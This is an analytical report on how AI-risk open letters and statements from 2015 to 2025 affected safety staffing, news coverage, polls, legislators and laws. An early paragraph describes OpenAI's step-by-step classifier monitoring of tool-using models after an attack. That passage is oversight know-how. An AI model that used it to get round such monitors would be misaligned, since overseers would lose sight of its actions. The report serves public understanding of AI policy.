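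Safety staff grew more slowly than the companies that employed them. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, when, by McAleese's count, about one in 200 worked full time on technical safety. His count covers only teams devoted to technical safety or interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It leaves out engineers who spend part of their time on safety, and at a large company those engineers may do much of the safety work.

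By 2026, the number of researchers had become an even poorer measure of safety effort. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI extended automatic monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. Classifiers examine each step a model takes and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which can alert staff. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, a large commitment that a count of safety researchers would barely reflect.

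### Why people joined

The extinction statement more plausibly affected people's careers than company policy. The signatures of well-known scientists and laboratory heads might have reassured researchers who, by Krueger's account, had feared for their careers. Hassabis believes the statement worked in roughly this way. He has said he signed so that credible people would be on record against the idea that there was no risk, and that the statement gave them an answer to sceptics such as LeCun.

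Any effect of the statement on safety staffing would be slow. A student who read it in May 2023 and decided to retrain might not have started a job until 2024 or 2025, and would have needed an employer with money to hire them. Open Philanthropy's grants for catastrophic risks barely increased in 2023, so some people the statement persuaded may have found no job to apply for. A headcount would not include them, or a professor who changed topic without changing employer.

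The research interests academics list for themselves are a little more revealing, because adding one is easy and doesn't require a job opening. In 2022 McAleese found 45 researchers who listed "AI governance" as an interest on their Google Scholar profiles, and in 2025 he found more than 300. That number grew much faster than his count of technical staff. The growth is consistent with the subject having become respectable, but the label also covers privacy, corporate compliance and the EU's AI Act, which people can work on without believing that AI could cause human extinction. Many of the new names may belong to people who were already doing the work and adopted a fashionable term for it.

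## News coverage and public opinion

Most people outside AI research learned of the statements from the news, so any effect on public opinion depended mainly on journalists. Coverage of AI risk can grow because journalists write more about AI in general or because they devote a larger share of their AI coverage to risk. ChatGPT alone could have caused the first kind of growth. The second is better evidence that warnings changed what journalists thought worth reporting.

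### Counting the stories

In October 2024 the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi and four co-authors published an article on competing narratives about generative AI. The University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024) describes three of them: future systems could escape human control, the benefits of rapid development outweigh its small risks, and immediate harms such as deepfakes are the real problem. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) describes a fourth, which balances the risks, and notes that Gilardi's team also examined the volume and sentiment of AI news. According to Hertie School's *Understanding the impact of narratives about generative AI*, the team warned that dominant narratives can skew policy agendas and research priorities, but called for more research into whether they do.

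The closest look at the months around the 2023 statements comes from Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*. They collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News and the Times of India. Half of their twelve-month period falls before the release of ChatGPT and half after it. The sites went from 132 such articles a month to 842. (The abstract calls this a tenfold rise, but the monthly averages give a little over sixfold.)

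Ryazanov and colleagues then used software to label the kind of situation each sentence about AI described, such as a warning or a risky situation. The share of articles with at least one danger label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and their number rose from about 50 a month to about 377. Had the share stayed at 37.7%, there would still have been about 317 a month. Roughly four fifths of the increase therefore came from journalists writing more about AI, and the rest from a larger share of articles mentioning danger.

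The tone of coverage did change. Language about warnings became three times as common relative to everything else. Two people read 400 sentences containing danger language, half from before ChatGPT and half from after. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were similar. Much of the increase came from sentences about fraud and other misuse, but sentences about vague threats from AI also roughly doubled.

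These findings don't isolate the effect of the statements, because they compare the periods before and after ChatGPT's release. The later period includes four months before the pause letter and two after it. The data end on 31 May 2023, the day after CAIS published the extinction statement, so they can't show whether the alarm lasted.

A longer period is available in Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, who used English-language articles from national news outlets in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, pick out the 16,312 articles that reported a negative effect of AI and sort those effects into categories:

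- societal risks, such as lost jobs and political deception: 50.6% of the articles
- legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy: 32.9%
- cognitive risks, such as over-reliance on AI: 14.2%
- unsafe content: 8.3%
- existential risks, including loss of control and human extinction: 7.2%
- environmental risks: 1.9%

Existential risk made up 7.2% of bad news about AI and about 2.8% of all 42,853 articles the team analysed. Right-leaning outlets covered it somewhat more than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%). These figures are approximate because GPT-4o often chose a different category from the human coders. Paywalls and dead links also meant the team could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles it wanted.

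An average over 34 months also does not show short peaks. If existential risk had made up 20% of the bad news for two months in 2023 and 6.4% in each of the other 32, the average would be about 7.2%, assuming equal numbers of articles each month. The figure is therefore compatible with a brief rise in attention in spring 2023, but not with existential risk dominating AI coverage for most of the period.

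Opinion pages could be more receptive to the statements than news pages, since researchers can write for them directly. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the opinion sections of leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 articles that were really about AI, which three academics read and coded. After ChatGPT's release, articles about short-term risks increased the most, while those about long-term risks, which include extinction, rose modestly. Neither the politicians, who wrote 14 of the articles, nor the computer scientists made long-term risk their main argument. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles on long-term risk, so a single persistent author can visibly affect opinion coverage in a country of Sweden's size.

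| Study | Material | Coding | Share on existential or long-term risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 18 free English-language news sites, June 2022 to May 2023 | Software, with 400 sentences checked by hand | Not counted separately; 44.8% of articles after ChatGPT used danger language |
| Allaham and colleagues | National outlets in 27 countries, January 2022 to October 2024 | GPT-4o, tested on 1,060 hand-coded examples | 7.2% of articles reporting a negative effect |
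| Bruinsma and colleagues | 74 Swedish opinion articles, 2000 to October 2023 | Three academics | 15% |

There is some evidence that news attention comes in bursts. Bruinsma and colleagues cite a study of mostly American news in which coverage of generative AI peaked around technical breakthroughs and policy debates, and stories about regulation and security increased at the same times. If so, a statement with no follow-up would stay in the news for a week or two.

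The question the pause letter raised seems to have lasted longer. Anthis and colleagues analysed newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. One of the three main debates they identified was whether to slow AI down or speed it up. The letter wasn't the only cause of that debate, because people who wanted to go faster and people alarmed by GPT-4 were also arguing about speed.

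### How journalists framed the statements

In 2015, as Krakovna had complained, reporters wrote more about superintelligence and famous signatories than about the research the letter requested. However, the number of such stories did not jump immediately. For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (2023), Nerlich searched a news database in June 2023 for articles that mentioned AI and "existential risk". She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, with a marked rise only from around 2017, two years after the letter.

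The 2015 open letter that appeared in the British articles was that summer's letter against autonomous weapons, not the January letter. This may be partly because the search relied on the phrase "existential risk", which a reporter who kept to the January letter's mild wording would never have used. The weapons letter also made a simple demand, a ban, which is easier to report than the January letter's list of research topics. Musk appeared more often in the British articles from 2015 onwards, alongside Bostrom and the astronomer Martin Rees. He had been calling AI an existential threat since 2014, so neither letter prompted his warnings.

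The pause letter also made a simple demand, which appeared in headlines about a movement to "put the brakes on" AI and about Google not committing to a pause. Other headlines covered the fake signatures and the researchers who objected to the letter's use of their work, and Reuters called the letter a "Musk-backed campaign". Broadcasters invited signatories to defend the demand. Russell argued on CNN that AI experiments must be paused, and Marcus argued on CNBC for a six-month pause. The letter had a documented, if modest, effect on the news, since these items would hardly have existed in that form without it.

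The extinction statement contained no request, so headlines had to focus on the danger and the people warning of it. The *New York Times* attributed the warning to "industry leaders", and *Fortune* led with Altman's signature. BBC News added detail from CAIS's own list of dangers, such as AI-designed chemical weapons, misinformation, the concentration of power and human dependence on machines, only some of which would lead to extinction. Within eight days, Columbia Journalism Review's *John Mecklin on AI as an existential story* (2023) treated the threat as a subject journalists needed to work out how to cover. This is close to what CAIS had wanted, though one trade magazine is weak evidence.

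The pause letter drew criticism almost at once. By the end of March 2023, the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and her co-authors had published a reply calling for attention to concrete short-term risks. In May, *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023) described fears about generative AI as an exaggerated "tech panic" and asked policymakers to pause new legislation on the technology until the panic had passed. Five days after the extinction statement, *The Independent* quoted Rees, who had warned of existential risks for twenty years, as expecting a "pandemic-scale threat" from AI but not the end of humanity.

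Both alarm about extinction from AI and impatience with that alarm appeared in the Swedish press before either 2023 statement. On 18 February 2023, nearly six weeks before the pause letter, the newspaper *Göteborgs-Posten* ran an article accusing leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later it published another, titled roughly "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems" in English. Moa Johansson, who co-wrote the second article, later co-wrote the Swedish study, and a colleague coded the article in her place. Both articles predate the letter, so neither can be an effect of it.

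### Polls on a pause

Pollsters began asking Americans about a pause within days of the letter. Their results differ enormously:

| Poll (all 2023) | Proposal | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 69% | 13% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | A temporary pause on some types of AI development | 51% | 25% |
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov | A legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |
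| Existential Risk Observatory, April | A pause of at least six months in training systems beyond GPT-4 | 24% | 39% |

The first poll, YouGov (2023), had by far the largest sample, 20,810 adults. But YouGov began the question by telling them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for the pause, and quoted the letter's phrase about "profound risks to society and humanity". People who had never heard of the proposal therefore learned who supported it and the main argument for it before answering, but were given no argument against it.

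Poll results also depend on the answer options. In Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023), a fifth of respondents took a neutral position. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, offered "maybe" as an answer, and 37% chose it. AI Impacts, which collected many of the polls, also warned that the AI Policy Institute campaigns for caution and that some other pollsters may have agendas.

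None of these figures shows that the letter persuaded anyone, because a poll measures how people react to a proposal when a pollster describes it. Many Americans may have been wary of fast technological change for years and would have supported a pause in March 2022 if anyone had asked. Others may have made up an opinion on the spot. To measure persuasion, a researcher has to ask the same question before and after people learn of the letter, or compare people who saw it with similar people who did not.

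In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory asked 300 Americans about the proposed pause in AI development, showed each of them one news item about AI risk, and asked again. It reported that support rose from 24% to 39%. Support reached 54% among those who saw a CNN interview with Stuart Russell or a CNBC item with Gary Marcus, both of which argued for the pause. It fell in one of the groups shown Fox News items, which included a video of the White House responding to concerns about AI.

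Coverage of the letter could persuade people, at least for a few minutes, but the size of the effect is doubtful. Each item had only about 50 viewers, and no comparison group saw an unrelated item. People asked the same question before and after an argument may also guess which answer the researchers want. A commenter on the study pointed out that the website supplying the respondents attracts educated liberals, and that 74% of its users had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

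Poll results on the speed of AI development vary in the same way. *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (Benton Institute, 2023) reported that 72% of voters in an August 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute wanted to slow AI down. In *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% thought it too slow and 19% were unsure, which leaves a little under half who thought it too fast. More Americans clearly wanted AI development to slow down than to speed up, but it is unclear how many wanted it slower or whether the letter influenced their views.

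### Opinion before and after spring 2023

Rethink Priorities also polled 2,407 American adults on the extinction statement on 2 and 3 June 2023, just after CAIS published it. It found that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. A month later, 70% of 1,001 voters agreed in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute. The 11-point difference may not reflect any change in opinion, because the polls had different organisers and drew on different populations (adults and voters).

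Agreement was also shallow. Rethink Priorities warned that people who agreed might not support policies that gave AI the same priority as pandemics or nuclear war. The most common reason for disagreeing was that other problems, particularly climate change, mattered more. In the organisation's April survey, only 4% of respondents had picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war.

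The best test of the extinction statement is a question that Rethink Priorities asked in both surveys, about how much people worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI:

| | Mid-April 2023 | Early June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 27% | 24% |
| A fair amount | 21% | 24% |

Hinton left Google and CAIS published its statement between the April and June surveys of Americans. Yet a randomly chosen June respondent had only a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent, where 50% would mean no difference. The June survey took place in the week of the headlines, when an effect on worry should have been near its peak, but it could have missed a slower effect. The April survey came after the pause letter, so the comparison can't show that letter's effect.

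In response to another April question, an estimated 66% of adults considered extinction from AI "not at all likely". When Rethink Priorities asked for a percentage instead in June, it estimated that only about 13% would put the chance at exactly zero, and the median answer was 15%. Because the question had changed, these results are not good evidence of a dramatic change of opinion. Someone who thinks the chance is 1%, the most common answer in June, could also have chosen "not at all likely" in April.

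Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* provides the closest thing to a before-and-after measure for the pause letter. The Observatory asked people to name three events that could cause human extinction in the next century, without mentioning AI. In December 2022, 6.9% named AI. In April 2023, 12.3% did, a rise of 78% (the write-up mistakenly gives 178%). If the two samples were alike, awareness did increase, though seven in eight people still did not name AI. The Observatory suggested that coverage of ChatGPT was responsible, and at least 80% of the April respondents in each group knew of the chatbot. GPT-4, the pause letter and Yudkowsky's article in TIME also appeared between the two surveys.

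### Whether extinction warnings mobilise people

People can agree with a warning in a poll without acting on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have brought plenty of publicity but very little public action. They say the extinction statement attracted the most attention of these warnings. Yet they found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after both 2023 statements. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on a teenager who had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot.

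They offer three explanations from psychology:

1. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss or avoid the message.
2. People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic.
3. People engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives.

Trippenbach and colleagues themselves raise a problem with the first explanation. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, moved public opinion even though its subject was mass death. They answer that in 1983 many viewers still remembered the Second World War, and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. This answer supports the third explanation but weakens the first, because the film should also have failed if reminders of death were enough to make people look away.

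Their surveys support the third explanation better. In June 2025 they questioned about 2,000 people in each of five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. They then tested messages on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and warnings about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers work for campaigning and policy organisations and recommend a particular approach. But they also say that early warnings of extinction moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

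The search data are weaker evidence than they seem, because charts of search trends usually show each week relative to the highest one, so a huge peak in 2025 can make a smaller one in 2023 look negligible. Even if the extinction statement failed to mobilise the public, it did not necessarily fail by its own standard, since CAIS had wanted to make the subject easier to discuss, chiefly among experts. The case against the warnings is only that they are ineffective as a campaign, which is separate from whether they do harm by drawing concern away from present dangers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, concluded that they do not.

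By contrast, a small survey from 2026 found greater concern about AI risk after a public talk. On 11 March, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared 89 audience members' answers before and after the talk. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similar, if companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%, while the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Agreement with the extinction statement, which the survey quoted word for word, rose from 93% to 96%.

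Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, which counts against the idea that most people recoil from talk of extinction. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. But everyone in the room had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Kestin and Soares also ran the event themselves, Soares as the speaker and Kestin as the moderator, and the audience answered straight after listening to them. The event lasted about an hour and included counterarguments and questions, so it was very different from reading a headline. It shows that an extinction argument can change minds in a favourable setting, but it did not test whether anyone then acted on it.

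The extinction statement has had a modest lasting effect, in that researchers have made it a standard survey question. Besides the two polls in 2023, Harvard's student association put it to 273 undergraduates in 2024, and about 40% agreed. Agreement ranged from 40% to 96% across the four surveys mostly because they asked different groups of people, so the results can't be used to show a trend.

PauseAI began protesting and campaigning in May 2023. The AI Policy Institute followed that August, trying to influence policy by showing politicians what voters think. McAleese's count of PauseAI's staff understates how many people take part because it leaves out volunteers.

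A campaign can change a law without a mass following. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with a measurable effect on policy since 1945. They add that elites and institutions largely decide the outcome when the public ranks an issue low. On that view, the polls matter less than whether the statements reached lawmakers.

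## References to the statements by legislators and governments

Within five months of the extinction statement, the British prime minister, the president of the European Commission and the secretary-general of the United Nations had all quoted or paraphrased it. US senators had asked witnesses under oath about the pause letter. These references show that the statements reached people with power over policy, which opinion polls could not show. It is harder to tell whether the statements changed any policy, because officials often quote a warning to support something they already meant to do.

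Suppose a minister budgets for a national supercomputer in January and quotes an open letter about AI when she opens the supercomputer in June. The letter helped her justify the project, but her plan has not changed since January. If she also announces a safety laboratory that was not in the January budget, her plan has changed and the letter may be a cause.

| Date | Who | Statement | What came with the reference |
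|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2023 | The White House press secretary | Pause letter | Nothing new |
| April 2023 | Twelve members of the European Parliament | Pause letter | A promise of rules for foundation models and a request for a summit |
| 16 May 2023 | Three US senators | Pause letter | Two of them rejected a pause |
| Late May 2023 | Rishi Sunak | Extinction statement | A promise to look at it carefully |
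| 12 June 2023 | António Guterres | Extinction statement, not named | Plans for an advisory body |
| 25 July 2023 | Senator Richard Blumenthal | Experts' warnings of extinction, no statement named | Support for a regulator |
| 13 September 2023 | Ursula von der Leyen | Extinction statement, quoted in full | A proposal for a global panel |
| 26 October 2023 | Rishi Sunak | Extinction statement, quoted in full | A new safety institute |

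There are far fewer official references to the 2015 letter. The clearest case is the National Science Foundation's call for proposals that August, and the evidence linking it to the letter is second-hand. In October 2016 an Obama White House report on preparing for AI concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent machines should have little impact on current policy. It recommended dealing with AI's existing safety, security and privacy problems while investing in research on the longer term. The letter struck a similar balance between current and long-term problems, but many computer scientists would have given the same advice without it.

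### The pause letter in Washington and Brussels

Fox News correspondent Peter Doocy asked the White House about the pause letter the day after its release, according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Doocy said that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI, and asked whether it would. Jean-Pierre replied that the administration had already addressed a number of the letter's concerns in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles published the previous October. She referred five times to a "comprehensive process" but announced nothing new.

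She cited the letter in support of a document that predated it by five months. She also did not mention the pause, which Doocy had not asked about.

Doocy then quoted Yudkowsky's prediction in TIME that without an indefinite halt "literally everyone on Earth will die". The transcript records laughter after he read it out, and Jean-Pierre remarked on Doocy's delivery. This seems to be the laughter that CAIS later contrasted with the government's interest in existential risk. A reporter who then asked about an American journalist held in Russia apologised for raising "a little more serious topic". Jean-Pierre said of the pause letter, "We understand what their concerns are."

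Two months later, when reporters asked about the extinction statement, she called AI one of the most powerful technologies of the time and said that "we must first mitigate its risks". Her tone was more serious, but the White House had already said earlier in May that it was "imperative to mitigate both the current and potential risks" of AI, according to the news site MeriTalk. MeriTalk also reported that Jen Easterly, who ran the US cybersecurity agency, had compared AI with nuclear weapons in April, before CAIS published the same comparison.

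The strongest official response to the pause letter was *A call to action on very powerful AI*, published in April 2023 by twelve members of the European Parliament (2023). The signatories included members of five political groups, among them Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the AI Act. They wrote that they shared some of the letter's concerns and disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements", but agreed with what they called its core message, that powerful AI needed "significant political attention".

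The twelve members did not endorse a pause, which was the letter's central request. They asked companies for more responsibility and openness towards regulators, and they invited other countries, including non-democratic ones, to exercise restraint. In effect, they took up the part of the letter they could use. That suited FLI, since Tegmark said in a China Daily (2023) report on the exchange that a key goal had been "to mainstream the conversation about policymaking and regulation". According to the same report, the members agreed on the need for political "action", a stronger word than the "attention" in their text.

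The members who referred to the letter also said they were determined to put rules for foundation models into the AI Act, and they asked von der Leyen and President Biden to convene a global summit. This comes close to a documented link, because lawmakers with control over a bill named the letter and promised to add those rules in the same document.

Before mentioning the letter, however, the members wrote that the arrival of powerful AI, and its rapid improvement over the previous year, had "prompted us to pause and reflect on our work". The AI Act had also been in draft for nearly two years, as The Next Web's *EU lawmakers fear AI moving too fast, call for global oversight* pointed out, and the member states had included general-purpose AI in their own version in December 2022. The summit was not among the letter's requests. The letter probably prompted the twelve to write when they did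 and gave them a well-known text to cite, but it is less likely to have given them the idea of regulating these models.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, also used the letter to urge governments to carry out AI ethics principles from 2021 that they had already agreed to. Two days after the letter's release, the Future of Life Institute wrote that UNESCO had "leveraged our letter" to press its member states for faster progress.

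### The Senate hearings

On 16 May 2023 a Senate subcommittee questioned Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer. According to *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record of the hearing, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, raised the pause letter late in the session. He said about 1,000 technology leaders, "everybody from Andrew Yang to Elon Musk", had called for a six-month moratorium on any further AI development, and asked whether they were right.

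Marcus, who had signed the letter, corrected him, saying that it concerned only systems like GPT-5 and had asked for more research on safe AI. Even so, Marcus said he had taken it "spiritually, not literally". He was more worried about companies releasing a system to 100 million people without outside review, and thought a moratorium should apply to such releases.

Altman repeated his April statement that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and added that it had no plans to do so for the next six months. For one company, this nearly matched the period the letter had asked for. But he wanted safety tests that a model must pass, "not a calendar-clock pause", and asked what anyone would do when the six months were over. He did expect that OpenAI would one day find something it did not understand and "need to take a pause", a description that fits the halts of 2026 better than the letter does.

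The senators who commented were no more enthusiastic about a pause. Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, said that America's adversaries would carry on and compared a full stop to "sticking our head in the sand". Cory Booker of New Jersey said that no existing body could enforce a pause, and added, "Nobody's pausing." Marcus agreed that a pause wasn't realistic and said he had signed the letter to draw attention to the problems. Hawley suggested that a pause might give time to develop safety standards, but he soon turned to the measure he preferred, a law allowing people to sue AI companies.

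The letter's policy list included liability and a regulator for AI, and several senators also wanted a regulator. Both ideas could have come up at the hearing without the letter. Altman proposed an agency that would license the most capable systems, which Lindsey Graham of South Carolina compared to the body that licenses nuclear power stations. Peter Welch of Vermont said he had introduced a bill for a digital commission the year before, so his support for a new agency predated the letter.

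FLI also sent the subcommittee a three-page memorandum, which Blumenthal entered in the record. Its inclusion is not a sign of special importance, because he also entered nine other submissions, including a report of more than 1,200 pages by the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

The subcommittee met again on 25 July, eight weeks after the extinction statement. All three witnesses, Amodei, Bengio and Russell, had signed it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Blumenthal opened the hearing by describing fears of "potentially even human extinction". He added that many experts besides the three witnesses had mentioned such a threat. He didn't name the statement, but given the timing, he very likely had it in mind.

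A search for four words, in the senators' opening statements only, gives a rough comparison of the two hearings. "Extinction", "existential", "pause" and "moratorium" do not appear in the May statements. In July, "extinction" appears twice and "existential" once, all in Blumenthal's remarks. Blumenthal chaired both hearings, and the extinction statement came out between them, so the difference is what one would expect if the statement had made "extinction" easier to say in public.

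Two hearings are far too few to establish this, and they had different witnesses. Blumenthal said that the July witnesses' written testimony had reinforced the fears he described, but those witnesses might have written much the same without the statement. The search also excludes the senators' questions. In May, two weeks before the statement, John Kennedy of Louisiana had already asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology "to kill all of us".

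A count over a longer period would also pick up the rise in attention to AI after ChatGPT. Hawley said in May that the Senate could not have held such a hearing a year earlier, because the public had hardly heard of the technology. Mentions of AI risk in Congress would therefore have risen from a very low base even if nobody had signed a statement. A useful count would need to measure the weekly share of AI debates that mention extinction and separate speakers who cite the statement from those who don't.

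Blumenthal's own position changed between the hearings. In May he had warned that the companies' scientists would "run circles" around a new agency without enough money and expertise. In July he said he had concluded that the country needed some kind of regulator, and that it should invest in countermeasures against AI systems that escape control. This counts here as a change of plan. But research on countermeasures was one of Bengio's main recommendations that day, and Blumenthal had read the testimony in advance. Bengio's testimony explains the change more directly than the one-sentence statement, which proposed no policy, although the statement may have helped make him an obvious witness.

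Blumenthal also explicitly linked a bill to testimony from earlier hearings. Witnesses had told the subcommittee that Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from many lawsuits, should not protect AI companies, and he said that he and Hawley had introduced a bill to that effect "based on that feedback". He did not attribute any such action to either open statement, and he again dismissed a pause, comparing the industry to a gold rush.

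### World leaders and the extinction statement

Sunak first responded on Twitter, where he announced no decision. On 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, he gave a speech that quoted the extinction statement in full as the view of hundreds of experts and announced Britain's AI Safety Institute. No other leader cited the statement so close to announcing a concrete decision. Yet he also said that the risk was not one to lose sleep over at present, and the institute grew out of a taskforce that his government had announced before either of the 2023 statements. The quotation helped him explain why a government should test AI models itself, but it does not show that he would have decided differently without it.

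At the United Nations, Guterres alluded to the statement without naming it. *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity* (Guterres, 2023), delivered on 12 June, refers to scientists and experts who had described AI as an "existential threat to humanity", comparable to nuclear war. *UN chief warns AI threat on par with nuclear war* (Massoud, 2023) linked his remarks to the statement the same day. His wording was stronger than the statement's, which called for the risk of extinction to be a priority alongside nuclear war but did not commit its signatories to thinking the two dangers equal.

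The UN Secretary-General was speaking about false information and hatred online, which the extinction statement does not mention. He said of the warnings about AI, "We must take those warnings seriously", then turned immediately to proposals the UN was already preparing, such as a Global Digital Compact. He also announced plans for a high-level advisory body on AI, according to Ghana News Agency's *UN chief says AI danger alarm bells 'are deafening'*.

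Guterres announced the advisory body in the same briefing, thirteen days after the statement, but he had already said in his 2020 plan for digital cooperation that he intended to set one up. The experts' warning may have made it a higher priority. *António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) on launching the Secretary-General's Advisory Body*, from that autumn, begins with the extraordinary advance of AI over the past year and a video in which he appeared to speak flawless Chinese.

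In June 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the alarm about generative AI was loudest from the developers who designed it. In July he told the Security Council that its creators had themselves warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks", according to remarks published by the United Nations. The signatures of company leaders gave him an argument that academics alone could not have provided.

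Von der Leyen made the most formal use of the statement, in her annual speech to the European Parliament on the Commission's priorities for the coming year, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (2023). After listing what AI could do for health care, productivity and the climate, she quoted the statement in full. ANSA (2023), the Italian news agency, reported that she then called for a global panel of scientists, technology companies and independent experts. She modelled the proposal on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for governments.

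Von der Leyen quoted the statement as a reason for international cooperation, but the statement did not call for the IPCC-style panel she proposed. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware had already recommended the IPCC as a model at the May hearing, two weeks before CAIS published the statement.

In the same speech, von der Leyen also promised legislation to open Europe's public supercomputers to AI start-ups so that they could train their models, according to Agence Europe's *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative to open up EU high-performance*. She may have seen no conflict with the extinction warning she had quoted, since a small European company with some borrowed computing time was far behind the leading laboratories. The extinction statement was easy for her to quote because it was compatible with nearly any policy, but her offer of more computing power to developers shows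 that she had not adopted the pause letter's view of what the danger required.

### The 2025 call for a prohibition

FLI released a more demanding text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. Under the proposal, the ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it.

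The superintelligence statement was as short as the extinction statement but, like the pause letter, contained a demand. It set conditions for ending the halt, rather than a date as the pause letter had, which answers Altman's question about what should happen after six months. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed, as did people from well outside technology, including Prince Harry, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

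This list was politically broader than those of 2023, but it lacked the laboratory heads whose names had impressed Guterres. The text is also harder for officials to quote. A politician can quote the extinction statement while announcing an institute, a panel or a supercomputer, but one who quotes a call for prohibition may be asked whether they support it. Officials will therefore probably quote this statement less often, but each quotation would be stronger evidence of the speaker's position. A bill that banned superintelligence until both of the statement's conditions were met would also resemble it in a distinctive way.

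World leaders spoke about superintelligence at the United Nations in September 2026. FLI reported that they had called for reining in the race to build it. It welcomed their appeals for pacing, coordination and capacity-building, but said that the situation required "practical solutions". Pacing is closer to FLI's position than anything Guterres or von der Leyen had proposed in 2023, though it is well short of a prohibition. The speeches also followed a summer of serious AI incidents, so they are weak evidence for the influence of a statement published eleven months earlier.

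## Laws, safety institutes and the pause letter's policy list

Of the three statements, only the pause letter listed policies that can be checked against enacted laws, and it did so in one sentence. Two weeks later its organiser, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), published a longer version for lawmakers, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), with much tougher requests. FLI wanted independent auditors to certify powerful general-purpose systems before deployment, and governments to make access to large amounts of computing power conditional on a risk assessment. It also wanted developers to be strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence.

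By December 2026 the US, the EU, the UK and two leading American states had adopted measures in most of the policy areas on the pause letter's list, usually milder than those the letter proposed.

| Policy on the list | US federal government | European Union | United Kingdom | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators for AI | None; a small testing centre without regulatory powers | AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models | None; a large testing institute without regulatory powers | New York: an office in its financial regulator, from 2027 |
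| Tracking of powerful systems and large computing resources | Compulsory reports from 2023 to January 2025; a voluntary framework since June 2026 | Developers must notify the Commission of the largest models | Voluntary access to models before release | Developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| Marking of AI output | No general duty | A duty in the AI Act, phasing in from August 2026 | No general duty | California: a duty on large providers from August 2026 |
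| Auditing and certification | Voluntary standards and tests | Developers must evaluate the largest models; outside checks for some high-risk uses | Voluntary tests | No compulsory outside audits in either state's main AI safety law |
| Liability for harm | No federal AI liability law | Product liability extended to software; the Commission dropped a separate AI directive | No law specific to AI | California: defendants cannot argue that the AI acted on its own |
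| Public money for safety research | $20 million programme in 2023 and 2024, a quarter of it from a private donor | Part of general research funding | £66 million a year for the institute, with another £120 million announced in October 2026 | California: plans for a public computing cluster |

Little has come of the letter's seventh item, institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. The nearest British measure is a promise of £10 million a year to study how AI will reshape jobs, announced in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

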